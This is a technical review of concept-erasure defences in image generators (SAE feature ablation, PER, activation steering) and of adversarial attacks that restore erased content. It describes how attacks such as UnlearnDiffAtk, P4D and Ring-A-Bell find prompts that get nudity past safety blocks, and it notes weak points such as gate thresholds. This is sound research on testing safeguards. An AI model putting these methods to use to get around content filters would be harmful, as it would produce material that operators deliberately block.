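# Robustness of feature ablation and activation steering in image generators to adversarial prompts

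## Image generators, concept erasure and the attacker's access

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an open family of generators trained on 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developers did not filter out images that the dataset's own labels marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore draw nudity and gore. Concept erasure methods stop a generator from producing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content while preserving its other abilities.

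Some of these methods leave the generator's parameters alone and change its internal activations while it runs. Testing is needed to determine whether such a block holds against an attacker who searches for an input that brings the concept back, and the result depends a good deal on what the attacker can access.

### From prompt to picture

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors called embeddings. A second network, the denoiser, receives the encoded prompt and a grid of random numbers, and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The sampler subtracts a little of that estimate and returns the result to the denoiser. Removing all the noise at once would be too hard, so this process repeats, often for 50 or 100 steps, until an image remains. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the grid is a compressed encoding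 of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

To train the denoiser, developers add known noise to real images and penalise the squared difference between the denoiser's estimate and the noise they added. Newer generators such as Z-Image predict a velocity instead of the noise, but *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats both families as one process that starts from noise and repeatedly applies a learned update.

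The prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers. At each position in the grid, such a layer compares the current state of the image with every token of the prompt and mixes in information from the tokens that match best. This lets "dog" shape one region and "meadow" another. A layer's output at one position and one step is a vector called an activation. In the blocks that *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses for erasure, each step produces a 16-by-16 grid of activations, one for each patch of the image.

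Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the pull of the prompt. The denoiser makes two noise estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy grid, c the encoded prompt and s the guidance scale, usually between 0 and 20. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image. Schramowski and colleagues built an early safety method on this idea. They compute a third estimate from a written list of unwanted content and push the image away from that content.

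### Editing the weights or intervening at run time

Retraining a generator from scratch on cleaner data costs too much for most purposes, so researchers modify finished models. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time suppression. Fine-tuning continues training with an objective that steers the model away from the concept; Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the usual example. Closed-form editing, as in Unified Concept Editing (UCE), calculates new attention weights directly, without further training. Fine-tuning and closed-form editing both produce new weights, which the publisher can release without the originals.

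Inference-time methods add code around an unchanged model, and they differ in where that code acts. Safe Latent Diffusion alters the noise estimate. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) subtracts a concept from the text embedding before the denoiser runs. SAeUron and its successor, described in *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), change activations inside the denoiser.

Changing an activation selectively requires knowing which part of it carries the concept. This is hard to tell from the raw numbers because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an added network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Cywiński and Deja's dictionaries have 20,480 entries each, with about 32 in use at any one position. Each entry, called a feature, has a direction, which is the vector it contributes to the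 activation, and a strength, which is how much of that vector is present. Some features match things a person would recognise. In SAeUron, for example, some become active on brick-like texture and others on a butterfly, whatever the style of the picture. Feature ablation suppresses or reverses the features associated with the unwanted concept and leaves the rest unchanged.

A steering direction is a single vector along which activations differ when a concept is present and when it is absent. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the two cases, without a dictionary. Activation steering subtracts that vector during generation, or removes the activation's component along it. The two ideas overlap because each SAE feature also has its own direction. Cywiński and Deja ran the generator on an empty prompt and added the directions of the features they had matched to a style. The resulting pictures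 had visible traits of Picasso or of pastel drawing, so these features do influence the image. The experiment leaves open whether features they had not selected could also produce the same style, and an attacker would look for such features.

Run-time methods are practical because one SAE can serve many erasure requests and an engineer can inspect the chosen features beforehand. Cywiński and Deja also make the stronger claim that fine-tuning tends to mask a concept, whereas filtering activations blocks it and so resists adversarial prompts. One obvious reason to doubt this is that a run-time block, by design, leaves everything the generator has learned about the concept in its weights and relies on intercepting it at one point during generation.

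### What the attacker may hold

The weakest attacker can only enter prompts and view the resulting images. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), this attacker knows which concept is supposed to be missing and may submit any text within a query budget, but has no access to the model's weights, gradients, activations, text encoder or internal safety scores. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, calls this a black-box attack. It also describes a gray-box setting in which the attacker can extract the denoiser's intermediate output at each step.

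Attackers with only black-box access to a defended model can still search for adversarial prompts using public models they run themselves. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes Ring-A-Bell as an attack that searches for prompts with a stand-in encoder and needs no access to the defended model during the search.

An attacker can do more when the interface accepts embeddings as well as text, because they can then use any point in the embedding space, including points that no typed word maps to. Textual inversion, which lets users learn a new token embedding from a few photographs of their own dog, can also learn an embedding for an erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests embeddings learned on the erased model and embeddings learned on a standard model with the same architecture. The second kind looks especially relevant to run-time blocks,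 which leave the underlying weights unchanged. If the service runs a public model, the attacker's copy matches it exactly apart from the block.

An attacker with more access can also use the defended model's gradients. A gradient shows how far each small change to the input would move the output towards the attacker's goal, so the attacker no longer has to search by trial and error. The prompt attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both need gradients. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, assumes a white-box attacker, who has the defended model's parameters.

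An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence, and white-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* distinguishes static from adaptive adversaries by what they know about the deployed model and the erasure algorithm. UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, includes nothing aimed at an SAE, even when an attacker runs it with full gradients against a model that an SAE protects.

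Finally, the attacker may have the weights and be free to change them. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) studies an attacker who retrains an erased model using the public checkpoint it was made from. This attacker can already generate images of the concept with the original checkpoint, so the attack is more useful as an audit of what erasure left behind than as a threat. Deng and colleagues compared edited weights with the originals and identified which concepts a publisher had removed, in seconds and without generating any images.

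### Why access to the weights ends the contest

Anyone with the model's weights can remove a run-time block instead of attacking it. Cywiński and Deja concede that their method is practical only where users lack direct access to the model, since the blocking mechanism would be "relatively easy to remove" in an open-source release. Cassano and colleagues present easy removal as an advantage, because detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes it as the main weakness of inference-time methods, and Zheng and colleagues rule out such defences for any model whose weights are public.

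Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds inappropriate images after generation. When Schramowski and colleagues gave the image site lexica.art prompts whose results they knew the checker would withhold, the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

Edits to a model's weights are harder to undo than a run-time block, because relearning an erased concept takes a training run, while switching off the block may only require deleting a line of code. Zheng and colleagues exclude later fine-tuning from their threat model because retraining can in principle bring an erased concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that erasure research has paid little attention to whether erasure survives such training.

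Robustness to adversarial inputs therefore matters for run-time blocks mainly in a hosted service, where the operator runs the block and outsiders can only send inputs. White-box tests don't match this setting well, since anyone able to compute gradients through the defended model could usually disable the defence instead. They are still worth running because they approximate the worst input that a patient outsider might find. An outsider could also plausibly carry out a white-box attack on a copy of the model. Cywiński and Deja have released their code and checkpoints, so an attacker who suspects that a service uses them could rebuild the defended model, optimise prompts against it and submit the results to the service. How well such prompts would transfer needs to be measured separately.

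### Scores and test beds

The literature mainly uses two scores. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from prompts naming the erased concept that a classifier does not assign to that concept, so a higher UA means stronger erasure. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept, so a lower ASR is better for the defender.

Researchers report ASR before and after an attack, but they define "post-ASR" differently. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use it for the successes that the attack adds, so the total is the sum of pre-ASR and post-ASR. Cywiński and Deja, who take figures from the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, use it for the total. For ESD on nudity prompts, they list 20.42% before the attack and 76.05% after it. Under the first definition, the post-ASR would be 55.63%. The total is more useful because it measures how often the concept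 appears under attack.

UA counts a ruined picture as a success, which is why it needs the companion scores. In-domain retain accuracy checks that other concepts of the same kind survive (other styles, if the target was a style), and cross-domain retain accuracy checks that concepts of the other kind survive (objects, in that case). Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, found that ESD and UCE both reached a UA of about 98% on styles, but ESD kept 81% in-domain accuracy and UCE only 60%. The classifier mostly labeled the pictures ESD drew in place of erased objects as "sea" or "trees". These pictures contained no clear object, only shapes resembling waves and foliage.

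*UnlearnCanvas* is also the benchmark on which the SAE methods report most of their results. It starts from 20 photographs for each of 20 object classes, all rendered in 60 styles by a commercial service. It uses 50 of the styles for evaluation and holds back ten. *UnlearnCanvas* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the images, with captions that all follow the pattern "An image of *object* in *style* style", and trains vision-transformer classifiers to recognise styles and objects. The style classifier is right on 98.8% of the fine-tuned generator's images, compared with 41.2% in a similar exercise with real paintings from WikiArt.

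The benchmark achieves that precision by simplifying the task. Every concept has a clear label and a stock phrase, and erasing "Van Gogh" means erasing one filter of a photo service. Even so, it exposed weaknesses in the weight-editing methods of its day. Under prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, all nine methods that Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested fell below 60% UA, and UCE dropped from above 90% to below 50%.

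To test defences against nudity and other harmful content, researchers use I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote, covering seven kinds of content, including hate, self-harm and sexual material. The prompts are not adversarial in themselves. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that many name the unwanted content outright and that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial generator, would have blocked 34% of them. Passing the unmodified I2P benchmark therefore shows that a defence can handle ordinary requests.

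UnlearnDiffAtk tests models on a small part of I2P by placing a few optimised tokens in front of each prompt. Its nudity subset consists of prompts for which the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces nudity, and the NudeNet detector judges the resulting images. Zhang, Jia and colleagues count 142 prompts in the subset and Cywiński and Deja count 143, so each prompt changes the ASR by about 0.7 percentage points. At its most aggressive setting, Safe Latent Diffusion let nudity through on 82.39% of the prompts. This method acts at run time, which did not protect it, but it modifies the noise estimate rather than the denoiser's activations.

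## How feature ablation and steering block a concept

The SAE methods that work inside the denoiser share a procedure that Cywiński and Deja introduced with SAeUron. At every denoising step, SAeUron takes the activations leaving one block of the U-Net, rewrites them as features, reverses the features associated with the unwanted concept, and passes the result to the next block. Later methods keep most of this procedure but change how the SAE learns its features or what happens once a feature has detected the concept. Other methods alter the encoded prompt instead, or push activations along a single direction without a dictionary of features.

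### From an activation to a list of features

Cywiński and Deja chose where to intervene by disabling the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time and comparing the resulting images. Disabling block up.1.2 removed the style almost completely, so they erase styles there. They erase objects at up.1.1, because disabling it damaged the objects more than disabling any other block. The objects were still visible, so other blocks must also contribute to generating them.

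At each position of the chosen block's 16-by-16 grid, the activation x has 1,280 numbers. The SAE treats every position separately. Its encoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

where W_enc is a learned matrix with 20,480 rows, one for each feature, and b_pre is a learned offset. The multiplication gives every feature a number for how well it matches the activation. TopK keeps the 32 largest numbers and sets the other 20,448 to zero. What remains in z are the feature strengths, and the decoder turns them back into an activation:

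x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. Training uses no concept labels. It minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. The training set consists of activations recorded at all 50 denoising steps for 81,600 simple prompts, which name the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas with and without its 50 styles.

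The reconstruction residual, x − x̂, accounts for 18.1% of the variance in the object block and 19.8% in the style block. Feature ablation cannot suppress anything in the residual, because no active feature represents it.

The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training data. Cywiński and Deja trained a second SAE on only half of the styles, then tried to erase every style. Unlearning accuracy was 99.76% for the styles in the training set and 51.00% for the others. This partial transfer is useful, but an operator who needs a dependable block should include the concept in the training data.

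### Choosing which features to suppress

SAeUron picks features by comparing activations from pictures that contain the concept, D_c, with activations from pictures that don't, D_¬c. Write μ(i, t, D) for the average strength of feature i at denoising step t over a dataset D. The score of the feature for concept c is

score(i, t, c) = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_¬c)

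The first term is the feature's share of all feature strength on pictures with the concept, and the second is its share on the other pictures. A feature that supplies 2% of the total on horse pictures and 0.1% elsewhere would score 0.019. Dividing by the totals keeps features that respond to almost everything from dominating the ranking. (The original formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

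Cywiński and Deja compute the scores from 80 prompts per object or 20 per style, and they suppress the features that score above a cut-off. For styles, only one feature passes the cut-off. For objects, they tune the number of features by hand on validation prompts, from one for cats to 30 each for trees and waterfalls.

Because the scores depend on the step, the selected features can change as the image forms. During the first ten steps, the procedure selects the same feature for cats and dogs. This feature responds to the heads of both animals, and erasing dogs visibly damages cats. The features selected in later steps separate the two animals much better.

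A high score shows that a feature is typical of the concept, but not that removing the feature removes the concept. Selecting features by score also misses those that help draw the concept but also help draw many other things, so these correlated features stay active.

The method also needs concepts with a recognisable look. Cywiński and Deja found that their features match visual parts such as a cat's ears or whiskers, but no such parts correspond to harassment or hate. On the full I2P benchmark, SAeUron reduced the share of inappropriate images only from 46.9% to 44.6%.

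### The gate and the negative multiplier

Once SAeUron has a set of features F_c for the concept, it changes their strengths during generation by this rule:

zᵢ′ = γ · μ(i, t, D_c) · zᵢ, if i is in F_c and zᵢ > μ(i, t, D)

zᵢ′ = zᵢ, otherwise

The gate zᵢ > μ(i, t, D) allows ablation only where the feature is stronger than its average over the whole validation set, which includes examples with and without the concept. This is meant to avoid ablating features at random when they are all weak. For a feature specific to one object, most of the activations in that average are zero, so the threshold should usually be well below the feature's strength on the object. TopK acts as an earlier threshold because it sets every feature outside the 32 strongest at a position to zero, so those features can't pass the gate.

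Because the multiplier γ is negative, SAeUron pushes the activation in the opposite direction rather than just switching the feature off. Styles need a γ of −1, while objects need much larger negative values, from −5 for frogs to −30 for bears, rabbits and waterfalls, among others. Cywiński and Deja describe μ(i, t, D_c) as a normalisation, but the rule multiplies by this average instead of dividing by it. It therefore pushes harder on features that are normally strong on the concept, and a γ of −1 is a plain change of sign only if the average is 1.

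To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that SAeUron has selected two features, A and B, for horses. Each has an average strength of 0.30 over the whole validation set and 0.50 on horse pictures, and γ is −20. At one position in the grid, A has a strength of 0.90 and B has 0.29.

- A is above the gate. Its new strength is −20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = −9.0.
- B is just below the gate. It keeps its strength of 0.29 and goes on contributing to the picture.

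If B had been at 0.31 instead, its new strength would have been −3.1. So a difference of 0.02 in the input determines whether B helps draw the horse or works strongly against it. An attacker who knows about the gate could try to keep the selected features just under it.

### Whether the residual survives

The last step is to decode the modified features. If SAeUron sent on only the decoded vector, the next block would lose the residual everywhere, including in pictures that have nothing to do with the concept. Cywiński and Deja state that they preserve the error term, which gives

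x′ = W_dec z′ + b_pre + (x − x̂)

Substituting the formula for x̂ simplifies this to

x′ = x + Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the example, x′ = x − 9.9 d_A: the original activation, moved 9.9 units away from feature A. If no feature passes the gate, the activation comes through exactly as it was.

The published descriptions disagree on the reconstruction error. SAeUron's pseudocode gives it as the difference between two feature lists. Each list has 20,480 entries, so the difference can't be added to an activation with 1,280, and the formula looks like a slip for x − x̂. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses SAeUron's suppression rule unchanged and also reports preserving the reconstruction error. The documentation of eval-learn, a library with its own version of SAeUron, describes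 a "residual correction" too. That version modifies only the half of the computation that uses the prompt, whereas Cywiński and Deja's original runs both halves of classifier-free guidance through the SAE.

The exception is Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. Their equation for SAeUron and SAEmnesia replaces the activation with W_dec z′ + b_pre and omits the residual. They most likely simplified the notation. If their experiments did follow the equation, the missing residual would account for some of the image damage they measured, but hardly all of it. The interventions raised the length of some activations from about 100 to about 1,000, and dropping a fifth of the variance would not cause that increase.

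On balance, the evidence suggests that SAeUron keeps the residual. This lets unrelated content reach the next block intact, but it also lets through any trace of the concept that the SAE failed to encode.

### Training the features to fit the concepts

SAeUron takes whatever features unsupervised training happens to produce, and a concept may be spread over many of them. SAEmnesia tries to gather each concept into one feature. Cassano and colleagues start from an ordinary SAE, use the score above to find the best feature for each concept, and then continue training with labels that they take from the prompts. The new loss is

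L = L_SAE + β (L_CA + η L_DC) + λ L_L1

L_SAE is the usual reconstruction loss, and β, η and λ are weights. The concept assignment term, L_CA, is the average of −log σ(v) over the concepts present in a sample, where v is the encoder's raw output for the assigned feature and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The term is large when the horse feature is weak on a picture of a horse, so training makes that feature respond more strongly. L_DC penalises correlations between object features and style features, and L_L1 keeps the total feature strength low.

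SAEmnesia applies SAeUron's gate and multiplier to that one feature at generation time. It uses two features for nudity, because the labelled prompts were "naked man" and "naked woman". The operator no longer has to search for the right number of features, so Cassano and colleagues count 7 settings to try per concept, compared with 210 for SAeUron. For their sample pictures, they started intervening only after the first half of the denoising steps, which reduced visible artifacts.

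Supervision concentrates the concept. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. A simple classifier that uses only the top feature of each object also recognises the objects about as well as one that uses every feature, so the assigned feature is enough to recognise a horse. Other features may still encode horses, because nothing in L_CA removes the concept from them. Only the sparsity terms push in that direction. The decorrelation term doesn't separate one object from another either, and Cassano and colleagues report that similar concepts within a group still interfere.

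Kim and colleagues take another route with SAEParate. They let a concept use several features but train the SAE so that different concepts produce different patterns. The training works as follows:

1. The encoder processes all positions of a picture, and a weighted average combines them into one list of feature strengths. The weights come from the cross-attention between each position and the concept's words, so the region showing the dog counts more than the background.
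2. The loss compares these lists between samples. It rewards similarity between samples with the same concept and penalises similarity between samples with different concepts.

With u for a list scaled to length one, the loss for a sample i and another sample j of the same concept is

−log [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ) ]

where k runs over all the other samples in the batch and τ, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Activations from neighbouring denoising steps serve as ready-made pairs with the same concept. Kim and colleagues also give the encoder a second layer, because a single matrix multiplication is not flexible enough to pull overlapping concepts apart.

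Combining both changes worked better than making either one alone. In a comparison of SAEs trained on an eighth of the prompts, the plain SAE reached 58.14% unlearning accuracy on objects. The contrastive loss alone raised this to 83.82%, the deeper encoder alone lowered it to 47.55%, and the two together raised it to 95.59%. The features selected for different objects no longer overlapped.

SAEParate keeps SAeUron's gate, multiplier rule and residual but uses fewer features. For horses, it uses 3 features and a multiplier of −0.75, while SAeUron uses 25 features and a multiplier of −25. The multipliers are not directly comparable because the rule also multiplies by an average strength that differs between SAEs.

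The benefit is largest when the target is a combination such as "dogs in cartoon style", and the model should still be able to draw other dogs and other cartoons. SAEParate removed 94.11% of such targets and kept the right object or style in over 90% of the related pictures. SAeUron removed 63.00%, and when it succeeded, it kept the style in only 16.98% of the related pictures. SAEmnesia removed 81.00% but kept the object in just 11.18% of the related pictures, though Kim and colleagues had to adapt it to a task it was not designed for.

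Comparisons between these methods need care because results for the same baseline, SAeUron, vary between papers. Cywiński and Deja report an unlearning accuracy of 84.23% on objects, Cassano and colleagues measured 87.16% with the released code, and Kim and colleagues list 78.82%. The lowest figure comes with the best retention of other content, so the differences probably reflect how strongly each group intervened on the features.

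### Using features only as detectors

Large negative multipliers degrade image quality. Cassano and colleagues recorded activations before and after SAEuron's intervention, using the median multiplier, and found that 27.6% of the individual values and 51.3% of the activations' overall lengths fell outside the original distribution. The denoiser was not trained on such inputs. A vision-language model found artifacts, such as grey blobs, in 57% of the resulting pictures, compared with 2% for the unmodified generator. In a sample of 150 images, human judges saw artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the automated judge flagged 39.5%.

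These findings also cast some doubt on the unlearning scores, because UA counts ruined pictures as successes. Artifacts appeared in 98% of SAeUron's bird pictures.

Cassano and colleagues conclude that SAE features are good at finding a concept and poor at removing it. Their alternative, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the features only as detectors and works with any of the existing SAEs:

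1. PER marks every position in the grid where at least one selected feature exceeds its dataset mean. This is SAeUron's gate, used as a detector.
2. It extends the mark to the neighbouring positions.
3. It overwrites each marked activation with a copy of an activation from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same grid.

In symbols, x′ = x at unmarked positions and x′ = x_other at marked ones. There is no multiplier to tune. If every position in the grid is marked, PER fills the grid with random noise.

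In a picture of a horse in a field, PER removes the horse's activations and adds more field. Using PER on top of SAeUron cut the artifact rate from 57% to 16.3%, while unlearning accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.16% to 85.37%. This partly answers the doubt about the scores, because it shows that SAE features can be used to erase concepts at a similar rate without ruining most of the pictures. But PER did little for dogs and nothing for humans, where the artifact rates were still 52.9% and 31.4%.

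Cassano and colleagues argue that PER keeps the denoiser working with familiar activations, since every replacement comes from the same pass through the network. This is true of each activation individually, but a patch of field in the middle of a horse may still be an arrangement that the denoiser would never have produced.

Unlike SAeUron, PER discards the whole activation at a marked position, including the residual and the unselected features. It changes nothing at unmarked positions, so its effect depends entirely on which positions the detector marks. Extending the marks to neighbouring positions is essential, because without this step unlearning accuracy for PER on top of SAeUron dropped to 49.12%. The selected features evidently miss some positions that contain enough information about the object for the denoiser to redraw it.

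### Features in the text encoder

An operator can also intervene before the denoiser starts. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trains an SAE on activations from the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, these come from the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers. The SAE for removing unsafe content has 3,072 features, with 32 active for each token.

The operator describes the unwanted concept in a phrase. For nudity, the phrase is a list of related words. The text encoder turns it into an embedding x_C, the SAE converts that embedding into features, and the system adds a scaled version of the result to the embedding x of the user's prompt:

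x′ = x + W_dec (λ · ENC(x_C))

ENC is the SAE's encoder, including TopK, and λ sets the steering strength. A negative λ steers away from the concept and a positive λ steers towards it, so the same method can also add a concept, such as a photographic style.

This method and SAeUron both use an SAE, but in quite different ways. Here the user's prompt never passes through the SAE, so there is no residual to lose. In effect, the SAE turns the operator's phrase into a fixed steering vector. There is also no gate, and the shift depends only on that phrase and on λ, so a prompt about a teapot receives the same shift as a prompt about a nude. The harm to ordinary prompts seems modest. On captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the image-text match score fell from 31.3 to 30.8.

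Interpret then Deactivate (ItD) also places its SAE on the text encoder, but it encodes the user's prompt and deactivates the features specific to the unwanted concept. It uses the same SAE to classify prompts by whether they contain the concept, so that prompts without it can pass unchanged. ItD is therefore closer to SAeUron's selective approach than to a fixed shift.

An SAE trained on a text encoder can serve several generators, because many generators share a few text encoders. An operator can also name a new concept to block without collecting any images. However, the intervention acts only on the prompt and cannot respond to what the denoiser is generating. Cassano and colleagues suspect that this leaves it exposed to attacks that exploit representations deeper in the model. An attacker who could submit an already encoded prompt would bypass it.

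### Steering along a dense direction

The usual steering direction is the difference between the average activation on pictures with the concept and the average on similar pictures without it:

v = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without the concept)

This direction is dense, meaning that it generally has a nonzero value in every one of the activation's dimensions. After scaling v to length one, there are two main ways to use it. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount α:

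x′ = x − α v

Projection first measures how much of the direction the activation contains, v · x, and removes a multiple of that:

x′ = x − β (v · x) v

Projection with β = 1 removes the entire component along v, and β = 2 reverses its sign. If an activation has a component of 3 along v, subtraction with α = 2 leaves 1, so part of the concept remains, while projection with β = 1 leaves 0. If the component is already 0, subtraction changes it to −2 and projection leaves it unchanged. Projection therefore adapts to the input, but it also removes negative components, which may be unrelated to the concept. Replacing v · x with max(0, v · x) acts as a simple gate that leaves negative components unchanged.

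CASteer applies this idea to the outputs of the cross-attention layers. It computes its steering vectors from activations recorded while the generator produces images, and the generator needs no further training. Finding a steering vector can still require a lot of data. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that SDID, an earlier method that finds a direction in the narrowest layer of the denoiser, needs 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images for each concept.

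By the formula for SAeUron with its residual, feature ablation also steers the activation, along a few dictionary directions, by an amount that depends on the input and only if the gate is open. Cassano and colleagues also test a more direct mixture, in which they shift the original activation along one dictionary direction at the positions where the SAE detects the concept. (As printed, their equation subtracts a negative multiple of that direction, which would strengthen the concept. They presumably mean the opposite sign.)

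A dictionary may not give better directions than a plain average. Cassano and colleagues cite work on language models in which simple methods steered better than SAE features did. They also cite a structural explanation, that a difference between two averages often requires negative coefficients on some features, which an SAE's encoder can't express. But a dictionary gives the operator a readable description of what they are suppressing. A dense direction doesn't, and it picks up anything that differs between the two groups of pictures, including the concept's typical background.

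Whether a projection edits activations or weights can be a matter of implementation. Suppose that the activation comes directly from a linear layer with weights W and input h, so that x = W h. Then projection with β = 1 gives

x′ = (I − v vᵀ) W h = W′ h

where I is the identity matrix and W′ = (I − v vᵀ) W. An operator can compute W′ once, store it in place of W, and get exactly the same pictures without any code that runs during generation. A public release would then contain no separate block for a user to switch off. The trick works only if the direction is the same at every step and the projection has no gate. A gated method such as SAeUron has to remain a run-time intervention, since no fixed matrix can reproduce a rule that switches on and off with the input.

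### What each method touches

The table compares the methods by what information they use and what they change. None alters the generator's weights unless an operator folds a projection into them, as described above.

| Method | What it reads | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Feature strengths after one U-Net block, at every step | One feature per style or 1 to 30 per object, where they exceed the gate | All other features, the residual, the other blocks |
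| SAEmnesia | The same, with an SAE trained on labels | One feature per concept (two for nudity), with the same gate | All other features, the other blocks |
| SAEParate | The same, with an SAE trained to separate concepts | A few features per concept, with the same gate | All other features, the residual, the other blocks |
| PER | Feature strengths from any of these SAEs, as a detector | The entire activation at marked positions and their neighbours | Unmarked positions, the other blocks |
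| Concept Steerers | A phrase that describes the concept | The embedding of every prompt, by the same shift | The denoiser |
| ItD | Features of the user's prompt in the text encoder | Features specific to the concept | The denoiser |
| Dense subtraction | A direction computed in advance | Every activation at the chosen layers, by a fixed amount | Everything perpendicular to the direction |
| Dense projection | The activation's component along such a direction | That component only | Everything perpendicular to the direction |

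## How adversarial prompts and learned embeddings are found

To defeat any of these blocks, an attacker needs an input that makes the defended generator draw the erased concept again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the goal as

minimise ‖SD′(z, y) − x_erase‖

where SD′ is the defended generator, z and y are the inputs the attacker controls, and x_erase is an image of the erased concept. Minimising this directly would be very expensive, because every evaluation runs all the denoising steps and the gradient has to travel back through each of them. The published attacks minimise something cheaper. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D compare noise estimates at single denoising steps. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion compare text embeddings and never run the denoiser. Concept inversion learns a new vector instead of choosing words.

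These attacks date from 2023 and 2024, when most defences edited weights or adjusted the noise estimate, but they are still the usual test for newer methods. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for example, used the four prompt attacks to test a defence that overwrites activations inside the denoiser.

### Fitting a prompt to a target image

UnlearnDiffAtk starts from a picture that contains the erased concept. The attacker adds known noise to it, runs the defended denoiser with a candidate prompt, and measures how badly the denoiser estimates the noise. The search looks for the prompt c′ with the smallest average error:

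minimise over c′: E ‖ε − ε_θ*(x_t, c′)‖²

Here θ* stands for the defended model's weights, x_t is the target picture with noise ε added at the level of step t, and E is the average over many noise samples and steps. This is the same loss that developers use to train a denoiser, except that here the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes.

Zhang and colleagues justify the objective by treating the generator as a classifier. A denoiser can label a picture if someone gives it several captions and picks the one that yields the smallest error. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives approximately

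p(c′ | x) = exp(−err(c′)) / Σⱼ exp(−err(cⱼ))

where err is the average error above and j runs over the candidate captions. The attacker wants c′ to be the most probable label for the target picture. With one alternative caption c₂, maximising this probability means minimising 1 + exp(err(c′) − err(c₂)). The attacker cannot influence err(c₂), so only err(c′) matters. With more captions, Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same objective by minimising an upper bound.

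The derivation identifies the prompt that best fits an existing picture. It doesn't guarantee that the generator will produce a similar picture from pure noise, because a lightly noised target already contains most of what the denoiser should draw. An attacker therefore has to generate an image with each prompt to test it.

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a few tokens to place in front of the original prompt, five for nudity and other harmful content and three for styles and objects. At each iteration, it adjusts the tokens' embeddings along the gradient and then replaces each with a vocabulary token. It stops after 40 iterations, which took about 26 minutes per harmful-content prompt on one graphics card. The attacker needs the defended model's gradients and a target picture, but not the original model. Target pictures from Stable Diffusion v2.1 worked almost as well against a defended v1.4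 as pictures from v1.4 itself, and pictures from the internet also worked.

In a control experiment, random text given the same 40 tries as UnlearnDiffAtk got 57.75% of the nudity prompts past ESD, compared with 20.42% without an attack and 76.05% with UnlearnDiffAtk. So about two thirds of the attack's gain needed no gradients. The result also shows that ESD is fragile, since random words can defeat it. Zhang and colleagues also varied only the starting noise and report 14.01%, but that figure is the average success rate per attempt, not how often at least one of 40 new starting points would succeed.

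### Copying the original model's predictions

P4D, which Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, introduced, uses the undefended model as a guide. The attacker takes a prompt P that produces the concept on the original model, generates the picture and adds noise to it. The search then looks for a prompt P* that makes the defended model estimate the same noise as the original model does with P:

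minimise over P*: ‖ε_θ(z_t, P) − ε_θ′(z_t, P*)‖²

where θ and θ′ are the weights of the original and defended models and z_t is the noisy picture. If the two models agree at every step, they should end up with similar images.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, derive a more general version of this loss. They ask when the two models would be equally likely to produce a given sequence of noisy pictures, and obtain the same squared difference summed over all steps. P4D is the special case that samples one step at a time. Hsu and colleagues also note that the attack needs both models, with architectures similar enough for their noise estimates to be comparable. If the target is a run-time block on a public generator, an attacker who can run the block easily meets both conditions, because the original model is the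 same generator with the block switched off.

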